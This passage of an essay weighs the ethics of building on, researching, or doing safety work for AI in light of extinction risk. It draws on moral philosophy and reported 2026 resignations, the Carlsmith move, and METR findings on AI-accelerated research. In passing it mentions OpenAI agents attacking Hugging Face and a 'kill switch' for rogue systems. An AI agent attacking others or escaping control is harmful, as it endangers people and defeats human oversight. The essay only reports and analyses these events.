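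When r is above 1, the sum has no finite limit, and the idea spreads until there is no one left to reach. But an idea that spreads this easily would probably have reached almost everyone without the first designer, so his main effect is to make it spread sooner. He has the most influence when the idea would not have caught on without him.

By the same reasoning, if Matuschak's public caution persuades other designers to leave dangerous projects alone, their restraint counts in his favour. But imitators may copy the product and ignore the caution, and he did not expect startups to adopt his ethics along with his designs. Keeping a product private avoids most of the problem, and he was not very concerned about software he might make for three friends.

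### Who answers for the imitators?

If 40 people copy a design, each of them decides to do so. Many people think that someone else's free and informed decision reduces the first person's responsibility for what follows. For example, a chemist who publishes a useful result is less responsible for a poisoning than the person who uses it to poison somebody, even if the poisoning would not have happened without the publication.

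Matuschak can use this defence more easily for some imitators than for others. An investor who notices a successful reading tool and then funds an unrelated AI company makes a decision that Matuschak neither wanted nor needed. A startup that turns his research into a product does what he relies on startups to do, which brings him closer to complicity. A student who changes career on his advice is somewhere in between, since the choice is hers but she may know much less than he does about the dangers.

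The defence also does more to reduce the designer's blame than to weaken the reason not to build. A consequentialist like Parfit treats other people's decisions as part of the circumstances of a choice. If publishing a design will predictably lead to 80 more products, the designer should count their effects, whoever else deserves blame for them. Each imitator should also count the effects of her own product, just as each of Parfit's four rescuers counts as saving all hundred lives. Someone who rejects consequentialism can give less weight to harm that happens only through other people's free choices, but it is hard to see why such harm should count for nothing when it is foreseeable.

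### What if everyone did the same?

When a person's own effect seems too small to matter, people often ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Two moral theories turn this question into a test. According to rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a person must be able to will that everyone act on her maxim, which is the principle she is acting on, including her purpose. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and her plan wouldn't work. Other maxims fail because, although everyone could follow them, a person could not consistently want everyone to.

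Matuschak reasons like a rule consequentialist. He first considers a rule that allows people to invent AI-based interfaces if the field seems low-risk, as reading does, and the idea seems highly beneficial. He expects that if everyone followed this rule, jobs would disappear at an unprecedented rate, and he can't tell whether the benefits would be worth it. He rejects the opposite rule, "Do not invent tools which displace jobs," because it would have forbidden the steam engine and the personal computer.

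He looks for something in between by considering why some inventions do more damage than others. People can adapt to a change that takes a generation, because some workers retire and others never enter the threatened trade. Typesetters who lost their jobs to desktop publishing could use some of their skills in graphic design, whereas assembly workers replaced by robots probably had fewer options. The damage also depends on whether an invention raises incomes enough to create work elsewhere, and whether the state supports people who lose their jobs. His final rule therefore forbids tools that are likely to displace workers much faster than retraining, new demand and social safety nets can absorb them. He admits that nobody could apply it reliably without knowing the future. Since he isn't confident that AI products comply with it, he avoids those likely to displace many workers.

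This policy would also do harm if everyone followed it. Traffic accidents kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so if self-driving cars would prevent half of these deaths, many people die for each year that engineers refuse to build them. Matuschak would rather tax the cars and pay pensions to displaced drivers than never have the cars. Waiting for the pensions before building the cars is better than never building them, but only if the pensions start soon.

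For catastrophic risk, the verdict depends just as much on how we describe the rule. The reading software fits every rule in this table, except possibly the last.

| Rule | If everyone followed it |
|---|---|
| Build any useful product in a low-risk field on the newest models | AI companies earn much more and can develop powerful systems sooner |
| Build study aids on existing models | AI companies earn a little more |
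| Build such tools only for a few friends | Almost no effect on the companies |
| Do nothing that could bring powerful AI sooner | AI slows down, but nobody may teach programming or design computer chips |

A designer who is free to choose the description can get almost any verdict she likes. She could include so many details about herself that nobody else fits the rule, so that "everyone" following it means only her. Rule consequentialists have a partial answer, because people must be able to learn and remember a rule before they can accept it, and a society can't teach a separate rule for each designer. That excludes such detailed rules, but the first two rules in the table are both simple enough to teach.

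Kant's test limits the choice differently, because the maxim has to be the one she really acts on. If she would be just as willing to build a tool for writing advertisements, "study aids" is not part of her maxim, even if it accurately describes her current project.

Matuschak's project does reasonably well on this test. Using AI to help people learn would still help them if everyone did it. But he also thinks that AI is moving too fast, so he can hardly want every designer to build whatever she likes on the newest models, which would speed it up. If he built freely while hoping that others would hold back, he would be making an exception for himself. His commitments remove much of this difficulty. If every designer avoided hype, required a large benefit before publishing and refused dangerous projects, AI would probably develop more slowly than it does now, and he could consistently want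 that.

Neither test explains why a designer should hold back when others don't. The best rule for everyone may be to build nothing on AI until it is safer, but if only one designer follows it, the world loses her product and the risk hardly changes.

### Habits that do not depend on other people

*When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, by the environmental philosopher Dale Jamieson (2007), offers a reason for restraint that doesn't require others to join in. Jamieson calls utilitarianism a "universal emulator" because it tells people to adopt any outlook, including Aristotle's, if that produces the best results. He argues that with a problem like climate change, people will generally get the best results by making their behaviour independent of what others do. Someone who recalculates each time can always find that her restraint is useless because too few others are restraining themselves,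 and if everyone reasons this way, nobody starts. A person with settled habits reduces her contribution anyway, and people like her make it easier for a shared norm to develop.

Jamieson understands virtues as dispositions that produce behaviour without calculation, though they don't rule out thinking. A designer's virtues might include describing a model's abilities without exaggeration, asking who needs a product before building it, and not treating a competitor's launch as a reason to hurry. These habits are especially useful for decisions that are too small and frequent to analyse, like whether to share an exciting demonstration.

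Matuschak reaches something similar through Buddhism and Aristotle. He noticed that a wish for approval and a fear of falling behind were drawing him towards AI projects, and he resolved not to act on those motives. He also asks himself whether he feels that he is trying to "get away with" something, which is a useful check on motivated reasoning. But he did not want to give up AI out of fear either, since Aristotle counts cowardice as a vice. So an appeal to virtue may favour building a good tool carefully rather than abstaining.

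One could object that all this is more about the designer's character than about the danger. People at risk from AI have no reason to care whether she is modest or greedy if the risk to them is the same. She might also become so concerned with avoiding wrongdoing herself that she abandons a tool that would have helped others.

Jamieson can reply that he recommends the habits because of their results. *The Value of the Virtues* (2014) distinguishes traits people have reason to cultivate from traits they have reason to admire, and Jamieson's argument depends only on the first kind. If habits of restraint make a designer's contribution smaller and set a better example, she has reason to develop them whether or not anyone admires her for it.

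This answers the objection, but it makes the value of the habits depend on their effects. Somebody still has to work out which habits reduce the risk, and Jamieson accepts that any theory concerned with both character and consequences faces this problem to some extent. For a well-known designer, avoiding hype is easy to defend, because she gives up little and limits the influence that could multiply her effect. Refusing to build anything on AI is much harder to defend, because she would also give up whatever good her products would do.

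Deciding without any regard to what others do can also be a mistake. A designer who has already decided never to use a company's models can't offer the company her custom in exchange for better safety testing. She also can't promise to stop using them if a hundred others do, which might persuade those others to join her. Jamieson says only that people should *generally* separate their behaviour from that of others, which leaves room for such promises.

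## Taking or leaving a job in capabilities research

Matuschak builds on other people's models but has said he would not feel comfortable researching more powerful ones. Jacob Coxon did that research for three years, then stopped. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a new model on enormous amounts of text, images and code before it learns any particular task. This is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from safety research. Coxon carried out this research himself, whereas a subscriber helps pay for it.

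### Why Coxon left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. He resigned on 8 September and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. In his view, staff at Anthropic understood the risks but raced anyway because they believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were.

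He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its concern. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. He also spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. Mint reports that he raised his worries with his managers and considered moving to safety research, but felt that this would still make him "complicit in the race".

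Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he kept his OpenAI shares, and it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. In November he added that a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation had been a major factor in his decision. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes a curve of training efficiency that gets steeper over time, on an axis without numbers. The positions of the points are illustrative, according to a footnote, so outsiders cannot check this part of his reasoning.

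Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, replying to him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Hubinger soon clarified that present systems pose little danger of this kind. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the resignation and Hubinger's reply as two responses to the same race. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree less about the danger than about what an employee should do about it.

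The announcement had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described alarm among lawmakers. International Business Times reported in *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* that Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, from opposite ends of American politics, both responded with their own warnings. Two safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, announced their resignations the same week.

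Coxon then suggested on American television that Congress let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term plan for slowing down, according to Mint's *'They want to slow down'*. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that development of the most advanced models had to slow, and that a "kill switch" for rogue systems would help only for a while (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, The Business Times). In November he called for a pause in 2027.

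### One researcher's share of the risk

Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff and that a year of its work adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, as in the subscription example. The average employee's share of the added risk is

0.01 ÷ 5,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that amounts to 16,600 expected deaths a year. The subscriber's average share was 0.28, so the employee's is about 60,000 times larger.

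The subscription example divided 83 million expected deaths among the company's customers, and this example divides the same deaths among its staff. Both calculations can be right if the company needs both money and labour, but adding the shares would count the deaths twice.

The marginal effect is smaller than the average share if other people would do the work anyway. If they would do 95% of it, the employee's effect falls to

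16,600 × 0.05 = 830 expected deaths a year.

Like the subscriber's figures, these inputs are guesses, and the 95% is only an illustration. Dividing the risk equally among employees also treats a receptionist and the head of pretraining alike, although one good idea about training may speed up a company more than a hundred ordinary jobs do. A former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher", which might put him anywhere from near the average to several times above it. But the result can stay large even if the inputs are far off. If the company adds a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, an employee who is 95% replaceable still causes about eight expected deaths a year.

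The calculation should also include expected benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI will one day prevent all of these deaths, and that a year of the company's work brings that day a year closer. The company then saves about 60 million lives, fewer than the 83 million expected deaths from adding one percentage point to the risk. If it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, expected deaths fall to 8.3million, far fewer than the lives saved. The comparison leaves out future generations, and it assumes that the medicine would otherwise come a year later rather than never. But it shows that even extraordinary benefits do not automatically justify a risk of one percentage point, because extinction would permanently prevent benefits that would otherwise only be delayed.

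A researcher who cites the benefits of her work must also discount them for replacement. An average share of the 60 million lives saved is 12,000, but if 95% of her work would happen without her, so would 95% of the medicine it leads to. That leaves 600 lives saved against 830 lost. Being replaceable makes her effect smaller, but it does not make a harmful job beneficial.

### How replacement works

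The excuse that someone else would do the job usually assumes that the company has a fixed number of posts. If one applicant turns down a post, the company hires the next on its list, and the only research lost is the difference between what the two would have done. But the replacement usually leaves another job. If that job was at a rival AI company, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, and the chain continues until someone is hired from outside AI or a post stays empty. The effect on total risk depends on how much AI research the whole industry has lost by the end of the chain.

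Some companies have no fixed number of posts. If a company hires every researcher who is good enough, nobody is waiting to replace one who declines. The very high pay of AI researchers suggests that good ones are scarce, so a leading researcher is probably much less than 95% replaceable.

Replacements also differ from the people they replace. Suppose that there is a 95% chance that the company will fill the post, and that the replacement would add k times as much risk as the original researcher. By taking the job, she causes

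16,600 × (1 − 0.95k)

expected deaths a year.

| The replacement | k | Expected deaths from taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly like her | 1 | 830 |
| Is 10% less productive, and so adds 10% less risk | 0.9 | about 2,400 |
| Is less careful, and so adds 10% more risk | 1.1 | about −750 |

A negative figure means she reduces the risk by taking the job. The figure becomes negative if the replacement is only about 5% more dangerous than she is, so arithmetic alone does not rule out the common argument that "someone worse would do it". But that argument is unlikely to be true of most capabilities jobs. The company preferred her because it expected her to make more progress, and a pretraining researcher's scruples do little to reduce the risk if she pursues the same goals as everyone else on her team. Being careful matters more in a job where she can delay a release or insist on a test.

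In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) argued that people can often do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it than by working for a charity. Someone else would do the charity job almost as well, whereas their replacement at a bank would probably not give the money away. He thought that this could sometimes justify even a morally controversial career. A researcher who donates $500,000 a year to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 saves 100 lives, but on the stipulated figures this offsets less than an eighth of the harm she does. To offset all of it, she would need a much better use for the money or a much smaller effect on the risk.

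### Does replacement remove the wrong?

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a chemist called George who cannot find work and has a young family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The colleague isn't keen on it either, but points out that George's refusal will not close the laboratory, and that the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with greater zeal. In the terms used above, k is well over 1.

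Utilitarianism implies that George should accept the job, and Williams objected that it makes this answer look obvious. On this theory, a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. George would therefore have to set aside one of his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make this the best way to limit the damage. Williams thought this attacks George's integrity, because it treats the commitments he has built his life on as one more item in the calculation.

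Coxon's discomfort about being complicit resembles George's, but integrity is an awkward reason for anyone else to rely on. A researcher with no objection to dangerous AI loses no integrity by building it, so integrity would give the least scrupulous people the weakest reason not to. Someone whom George's rival later poisons could also reasonably ask why George's convictions mattered more than their own life. Williams was trying to show that utilitarianism leaves something out, not to offer a rule for choosing jobs.

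Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) also discusses a scientist who takes a job in weapons research and says that someone else would have taken it. Glover was much more sympathetic to counting consequences. He thought people who give this excuse are sometimes right about an act's direct effects but often overlook the side effects that arise when one person's decision influences others, who influence others in turn. He was wary of the idea that a person must not do certain things even if her refusal prevents nothing, since refusing can amount to keeping her conscience clear while other people suffer as a result.

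A case with no side effects makes it easier to see what replacement can excuse. Suppose a gangster hires a killer and has another waiting in case he refuses. If the first man shoots, the victim loses perhaps a few minutes of life, since the second would have killed him anyway. Yet nobody would accept the second killer's existence as a defence. The case is even clearer than Parfit's two gunmen, because only the man who took the job kills anybody.

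So an act can be wrong even if someone else would have done it with the same result. But the killer acts wrongly because his victim had a right not to be shot. The researcher does something comparable only if it is wrong for her company to impose its risks on everyone else. If it is, she is knowingly taking part in wronging people, even if someone else would have taken her job.

This reason can still be outweighed. If George could secretly delay the weapons by ten years by taking the job, most people would think he may take it, and some would think he must. A capabilities researcher who speeds up her company's work has no such achievement to weigh against this reason. She also can't be certain that someone else would replace her if she refused, so the effect of her work gives her another reason not to take the job.

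### Arguments for staying

Besides the benefits of AI, employees who share Coxon's fears but stay appeal to the race with rivals and to their influence inside the company. The race is what divides him from Anthropic. Its strength depends on how much safer the careful company is and how much its participation speeds everybody up. Suppose that the risk is 15% if only careless companies build superintelligence. A careful company enters the race and has a 40% chance of winning it, in which case the risk is 10%. If its entry changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall to

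0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15% = 13%.

But one more competitor leaves them all less time for safety work. If this adds one percentage point to the risk, whichever company wins, the total is 14%, and entering was still worthwhile. If it adds three points, the total is 16%, and the careful company has increased the risk even though it entered to reduce it.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, and employees have a strong interest in believing the more convenient one. Each company can also make the same argument for itself. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them later said they had felt that safety was not the priority at OpenAI. Their new company gave OpenAI's staff another competitor to worry about. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about both OpenAI and China. In his posts, which Yeniçağ translated at length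 in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argued that joining the race requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He is right to put the burden of proof on the company, since it is the one imposing the risk. However, his position also requires some confidence that companies can agree to slow down, and he wrote that he was optimistic about this.

The argument from influence requires an employee to change her company surprisingly little. On the stipulated figures, the company causes 83 million expected deaths a year and a replaceable employee causes 830, so she cancels her own contribution if she persuades the company to reduce the risk it adds by one part in 100,000. *Devil’s Advocate*, an online reply to the researcher Nate Soares, argues similarly that things are more likely to go well if more thoughtful and conscientious people work at companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

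Such a small influence would be impossible to detect, though, and it could just as easily increase the risk. A respected and worried researcher may reassure her colleagues that the company is in good hands, or help it to recruit. Her colleagues, her pay and the excitement of the work may also change her more than she changes the company. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the engineer Antonin (2026) tells people who claim to change a company from within to show what they have changed. This is a useful test for someone deciding whether to stay another year, but it is weaker as an argument that influence never works. His two examples, Coxon and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, both left, and someone who stayed and quietly talked her managers out of a dangerous release could rarely prove it.

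### The call to quit

Coxon ended his posts with an appeal to researchers at other laboratories, asking whether they should keep their heads down because it is "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. People who worry about AI risk then argued online about whether resigning was the best response.

Some proposed that employees stay in their posts, openly refuse to do harmful work, and let the company decide whether to fire them. Firing someone for refusing to make AI more dangerous would embarrass the company, and until then colleagues would see that refusal is possible. Critics replied that managers would more likely move the person to a harmless post and wait for a better excuse to fire them. Deciding which tasks to refuse is also hard, since nearly everything a laboratory does helps it build the next model. Outsiders can easily verify that somebody has left,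 but they can't tell whether somebody who stayed is resisting or just wants to keep her salary.

Refusing to do capabilities work has one clear advantage over resigning, because the company may not hire a replacement while the post is filled. If it doesn't, an employee who refuses for six months prevents six months of that work, whereas one who resigns prevents only the small part that nobody else takes over. But she must refuse openly, since taking the salary while pretending to work would be dishonest.

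Resignation works mainly through what other people learn from it. Coxon accepted that his own departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Suppose, though, that the publicity gave him a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a law that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This would save

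1/10,000 × 0.01 × 8.3 billion = 8,300 expected lives,

ten times the 830 that he would save in a year by withdrawing his labour. Hubinger and Marks also stated their views publicly because he had stated his.

Other researchers who resign should not expect the attention Coxon received. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists eleven earlier departures with public criticism, starting with Anthropic's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. None of these departures seems to have alarmed Congress as Coxon's did. He came forward weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, when many people were ready to listen. The next resignation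 may attract less interest, or it may add to the impression that something is wrong.

### When AI does the research

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI itself, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The gain may be smaller on messy tasks that can't be graded automatically. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions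 to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Automation raises a researcher's average share of the risk but lowers her marginal effect. If the company needed only 500 people, with AI doing the rest, and still added one percentage point of risk a year, each person's average share would rise tenfold, to 166,000 expected deaths. But if AI systems could take over 99.9% of her work when she left, her marginal effect would be only 166 expected deaths, a fifth of what it was before. Whether she would feel more or less responsible therefore depends on whether she judges herself by her share or by what her resignation would change.

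For now, the opposite may be true of the best researchers. If AI can run experiments but can't choose the important ones, a researcher with good judgment directs far more work than before, and the company would lose all of that work if she left and it couldn't find anyone else with the same judgment. Her marginal effect is then highest just before AI can choose the important experiments itself. Coxon believes that improvements to algorithms are close to being automated. If he is right, employees who intend to use their labour as leverage have little time left to do so.

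### Resigning alone and acting together

A company can replace one researcher much more easily than a thousand. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees leave at once, and that the company can recover only half of their work within the year. They prevent

1,000 × 16,600 × 0.5 = 8.3 million expected deaths,

or 8,300 each, ten times as much as one of them would prevent by leaving alone. This assumes that they leave the industry, as Coxon did. If they all joined a rival, they might prevent nothing.

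The largest joint action so far was much milder than this. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures and a call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, while KSL reports nearly 1,400 and an appeal to the American government to regulate. The signatories kept their jobs, so the letter did not itself reduce capabilities research. But it showed that the fear was widespread among people who understand the technology, which a single resignation cannot do. The signatories also avoided the objection that a rival would take over the work, because they asked for something that would bind every company.

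Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so a government may reasonably wonder how strongly the signatories believe what they signed. They could make a more serious commitment without acting alone. For example, employees at every leading company could promise to stop capabilities work on a certain date if 2,000 others made the same promise. Nobody would have to give up her job for a gesture, and a worried employee could no longer say that her refusal would be useless. The hard part would be getting people to keep the promise.

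*A frontier AI company should shut down* makes a similar point about whole companies. If a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might end the human race, governments and competitors would probably take the danger more seriously. People who argue that someone else will build it assume that governments and competitors won't change their behaviour, but the closure might lead them to. The essay concedes that a shutdown probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself. One commenter doubted that the public would take a shutdown seriously unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic, since people would assume that a smaller firm had run out of money.

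People often compare researchers who leave AI companies with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944. He hated the idea of the bomb, but he feared Germany would build one first and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their attempt, he left. Very few other scientists left the project on moral grounds.

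His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States used eight months later. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his resignation could not influence anybody at the time. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

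A collective protest in 1945 also failed. About 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman in time. The petition and Rotblat's departure both came when the work was nearly finished and the government no longer depended on any particular scientist's goodwill.

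Rotblat had an easier argument to make than Coxon, since he had joined because of a race and left when it was over. An AI researcher who gives the race as her reason for working can still point to rivals. But most of Rotblat's colleagues had given the same reason for joining, and they stayed when it no longer applied. Looking back in 1985, he thought that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. A researcher who says she works on dangerous systems only because of her company's rivals should therefore be able to say now what would make her stop.

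## Doing safety work inside a company one thinks dangerous

Jacob Coxon considered moving to safety research at Anthropic but decided that it would still make him complicit in the race. Ten months before Coxon resigned, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had decided to take a safety-related job at the company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) explains why he was joining even though he thought the kind of technology Anthropic builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future.

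Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team that studied the risks of AI. At Anthropic he was to help design the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He said in a talk at Yale in March 2026 that he had helped to write it (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

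### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company with some of the most powerful models can study their dangerous behaviour and publish what it finds, set an example for its rivals, and support regulation with some authority. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He has doubts about this test, because if the company didn't exist, its staff would be doing other things, some of which might be more useful. He is also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would badly damage its business.

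He doesn't think his decision depends on this judgment. Even if Anthropic is harmful overall, his own work there could still do more good than harm. He believes some people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more harmful than Anthropic.

He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his opinion, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, so the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else otherwise will. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not allow it. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own, or that people who worry about safety should refuse to work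 there.

Carlsmith also says he would have a strong reason to leave Anthropic if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. He hopes that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He thinks the most likely reason for him to leave is that he could do better work elsewhere. These reasons do not include a specific level of risk, or a decision by Anthropic, that would make him resign.

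### The company, the job and the project

People arguing about such jobs often fail to separate what effect the company has on the world, what effect one particular job has, and whether a person may join a wrongful project to improve it. The main moral views treat these questions differently.

| View | The company's effect | The job's effect | Joining a wrongful project to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
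| Consequentialist | Matters mainly as a clue to the job's effect | Decides the matter, in comparison with her other options | Permissible if it has the best expected result |
| Rights-based | A good total does not justify endangering people without a fair procedure | Lowering the danger wrongs nobody, but adding to it needs a justification | Permissible if she doesn't have to wrong anyone herself |
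| Complicity | A company can do wrong even if things turn out well | A good effect does not take her out of the project | She shares responsibility for the project, but good reasons can outweigh this |

In a footnote, Carlsmith starts with the consequentialist view that a new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful institution should therefore expect to do harm. The good her particular work does can outweigh this harm, but she has to examine her own case and allow for bias and uncertainty.

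Carlsmith then says that a job with good consequences might still be impermissible, either because taking it breaks a moral rule or because of how a person's choice to take it relates to other people's choices. Under some decision theories, a person should consider what everyone who reasons as she does will choose, or follow the policy she would have picked before she knew her own position. Carlsmith does not try to settle these questions, but he reports a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. He concludes that if this intuition is reliable, showing that Anthropic is harmful isn't enough to show that nobody should work there. It doesn't follow that joining harmful institutions is generally permissible.

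His point about other people's choices can make a large difference. Suppose that 500 people take safety jobs at a company, and that each one's research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Suppose also that a visible safety team attracts recruits and investors, which speeds up the company's work and adds 1,000 in a million to the risk, but that the first 50 safety researchers are enough to produce this whole effect. If one of the 500 leaves, the risk rises by one in a million. If they all leave, it falls by

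1,000 − 500 = 500 in a million.

Each of the 500 researchers reduces the risk by staying, although together they increase it. A researcher who considers only her marginal effect should stay. But if she expects the other 499 to reason as she does and reach the same decision, she has a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith discusses a similar argument for an Anthropic shutdown and rejects it because some rivals would race whatever anyone else did. That is a reasonable answer about rivals, but his fellow safety researchers share his fears and have read the same arguments, so their choices are probably correlated with his. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, considers this possibility in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expects that if everyone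 who thinks as he does stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly. He would welcome the delay itself but thinks the overall result would be bad. So he believes that safety-minded staff as a group reduce the risk more than they increase it, and the argument depends on whether he is right.

On the complicity view, people whose help the project needs are the hardest to excuse. Few people would blame someone who joined Parfit's torturers to sabotage the torture by secretly turning down their machines. A doctor who keeps the machines from killing anyone may also reduce the harm, but the torturers want her there, and her work helps them continue. An AI company likewise hires safety researchers openly and relies on their work when it releases a model. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the torturers intend their victims to suffer, while an AI company wants to avoid a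 catastrophe. But on Kutz's account, a safety researcher still takes part in building the company's models and is accountable for what those models do.

So even if she was right to join, she can't treat the company's decisions as other people's business. Carlsmith seems to accept something like this when he writes that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face its part in the danger directly.

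On a rights-based view, whether a safety researcher acts wrongly depends largely on her tasks. If the company wrongs people by endangering them without a fair procedure, a researcher who only reduces the danger does not commit that wrong. If she has to certify that a model is safe enough to release when she doubts it, she is like the mechanic who approves faulty brakes.

### When the work might help or harm

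A chatbot subscriber mostly has to worry about the size of her effect, but a safety researcher may not know whether her work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Carlsmith calls this problem "sign-uncertainty" and finds it in most work on AI.

Safety work at an AI company can improve the company's product. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) asked members of the effective altruism movement (EAs) not to criticise one another for taking safety jobs at AI companies. A commenter, Habryka, replied that a company can easily label work "AI safety" when its main purpose is to make money. He mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This may make a model somewhat safer, but he thought its main result was billions of extra dollars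 for AI companies. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people still disagree about whether such methods lead towards safe AI or are simply commercial innovations.

A safety researcher can also do harm by lending the company her reputation. Carlsmith admits people may take his move as a sign that he approves of Anthropic more than he does, and he wrote his post partly to prevent this. He also accepts that he is helping to concentrate safety researchers at one company, which may leave governments and charities short of them and encourage everyone to think alike. But he thinks people who worry about AI have sometimes been too wary of safety work that might speed up AI development.

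Suppose that a researcher's work will change the chance of extinction by one in a million, which amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, and that she thinks it 60% likely that the change will be a reduction. In expectation she saves

0.6 × 8,300 − 0.4 × 8,300 = 1,660 lives.

If she thinks a reduction is only 45% likely, the result is

0.45 × 8,300 − 0.55 × 8,300 = −830,

so she should expect to cost 830 lives. Few people could say with any confidence which of the two percentages is closer to the truth.

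The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this kind of ignorance in *Cluelessness* (2016). Even helping someone across the road may change the course of history, but such random effects cancel out in expectation, like the storms in Broome's chaotic atmosphere. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves is more troubled by cases in which a person has specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Mosquito nets, for example, save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, which could make later generations better or worse off. Safety research at an AI company is another case, because it might help in some specific ways and hurt in others, and we can't assume that these effects cancel out.

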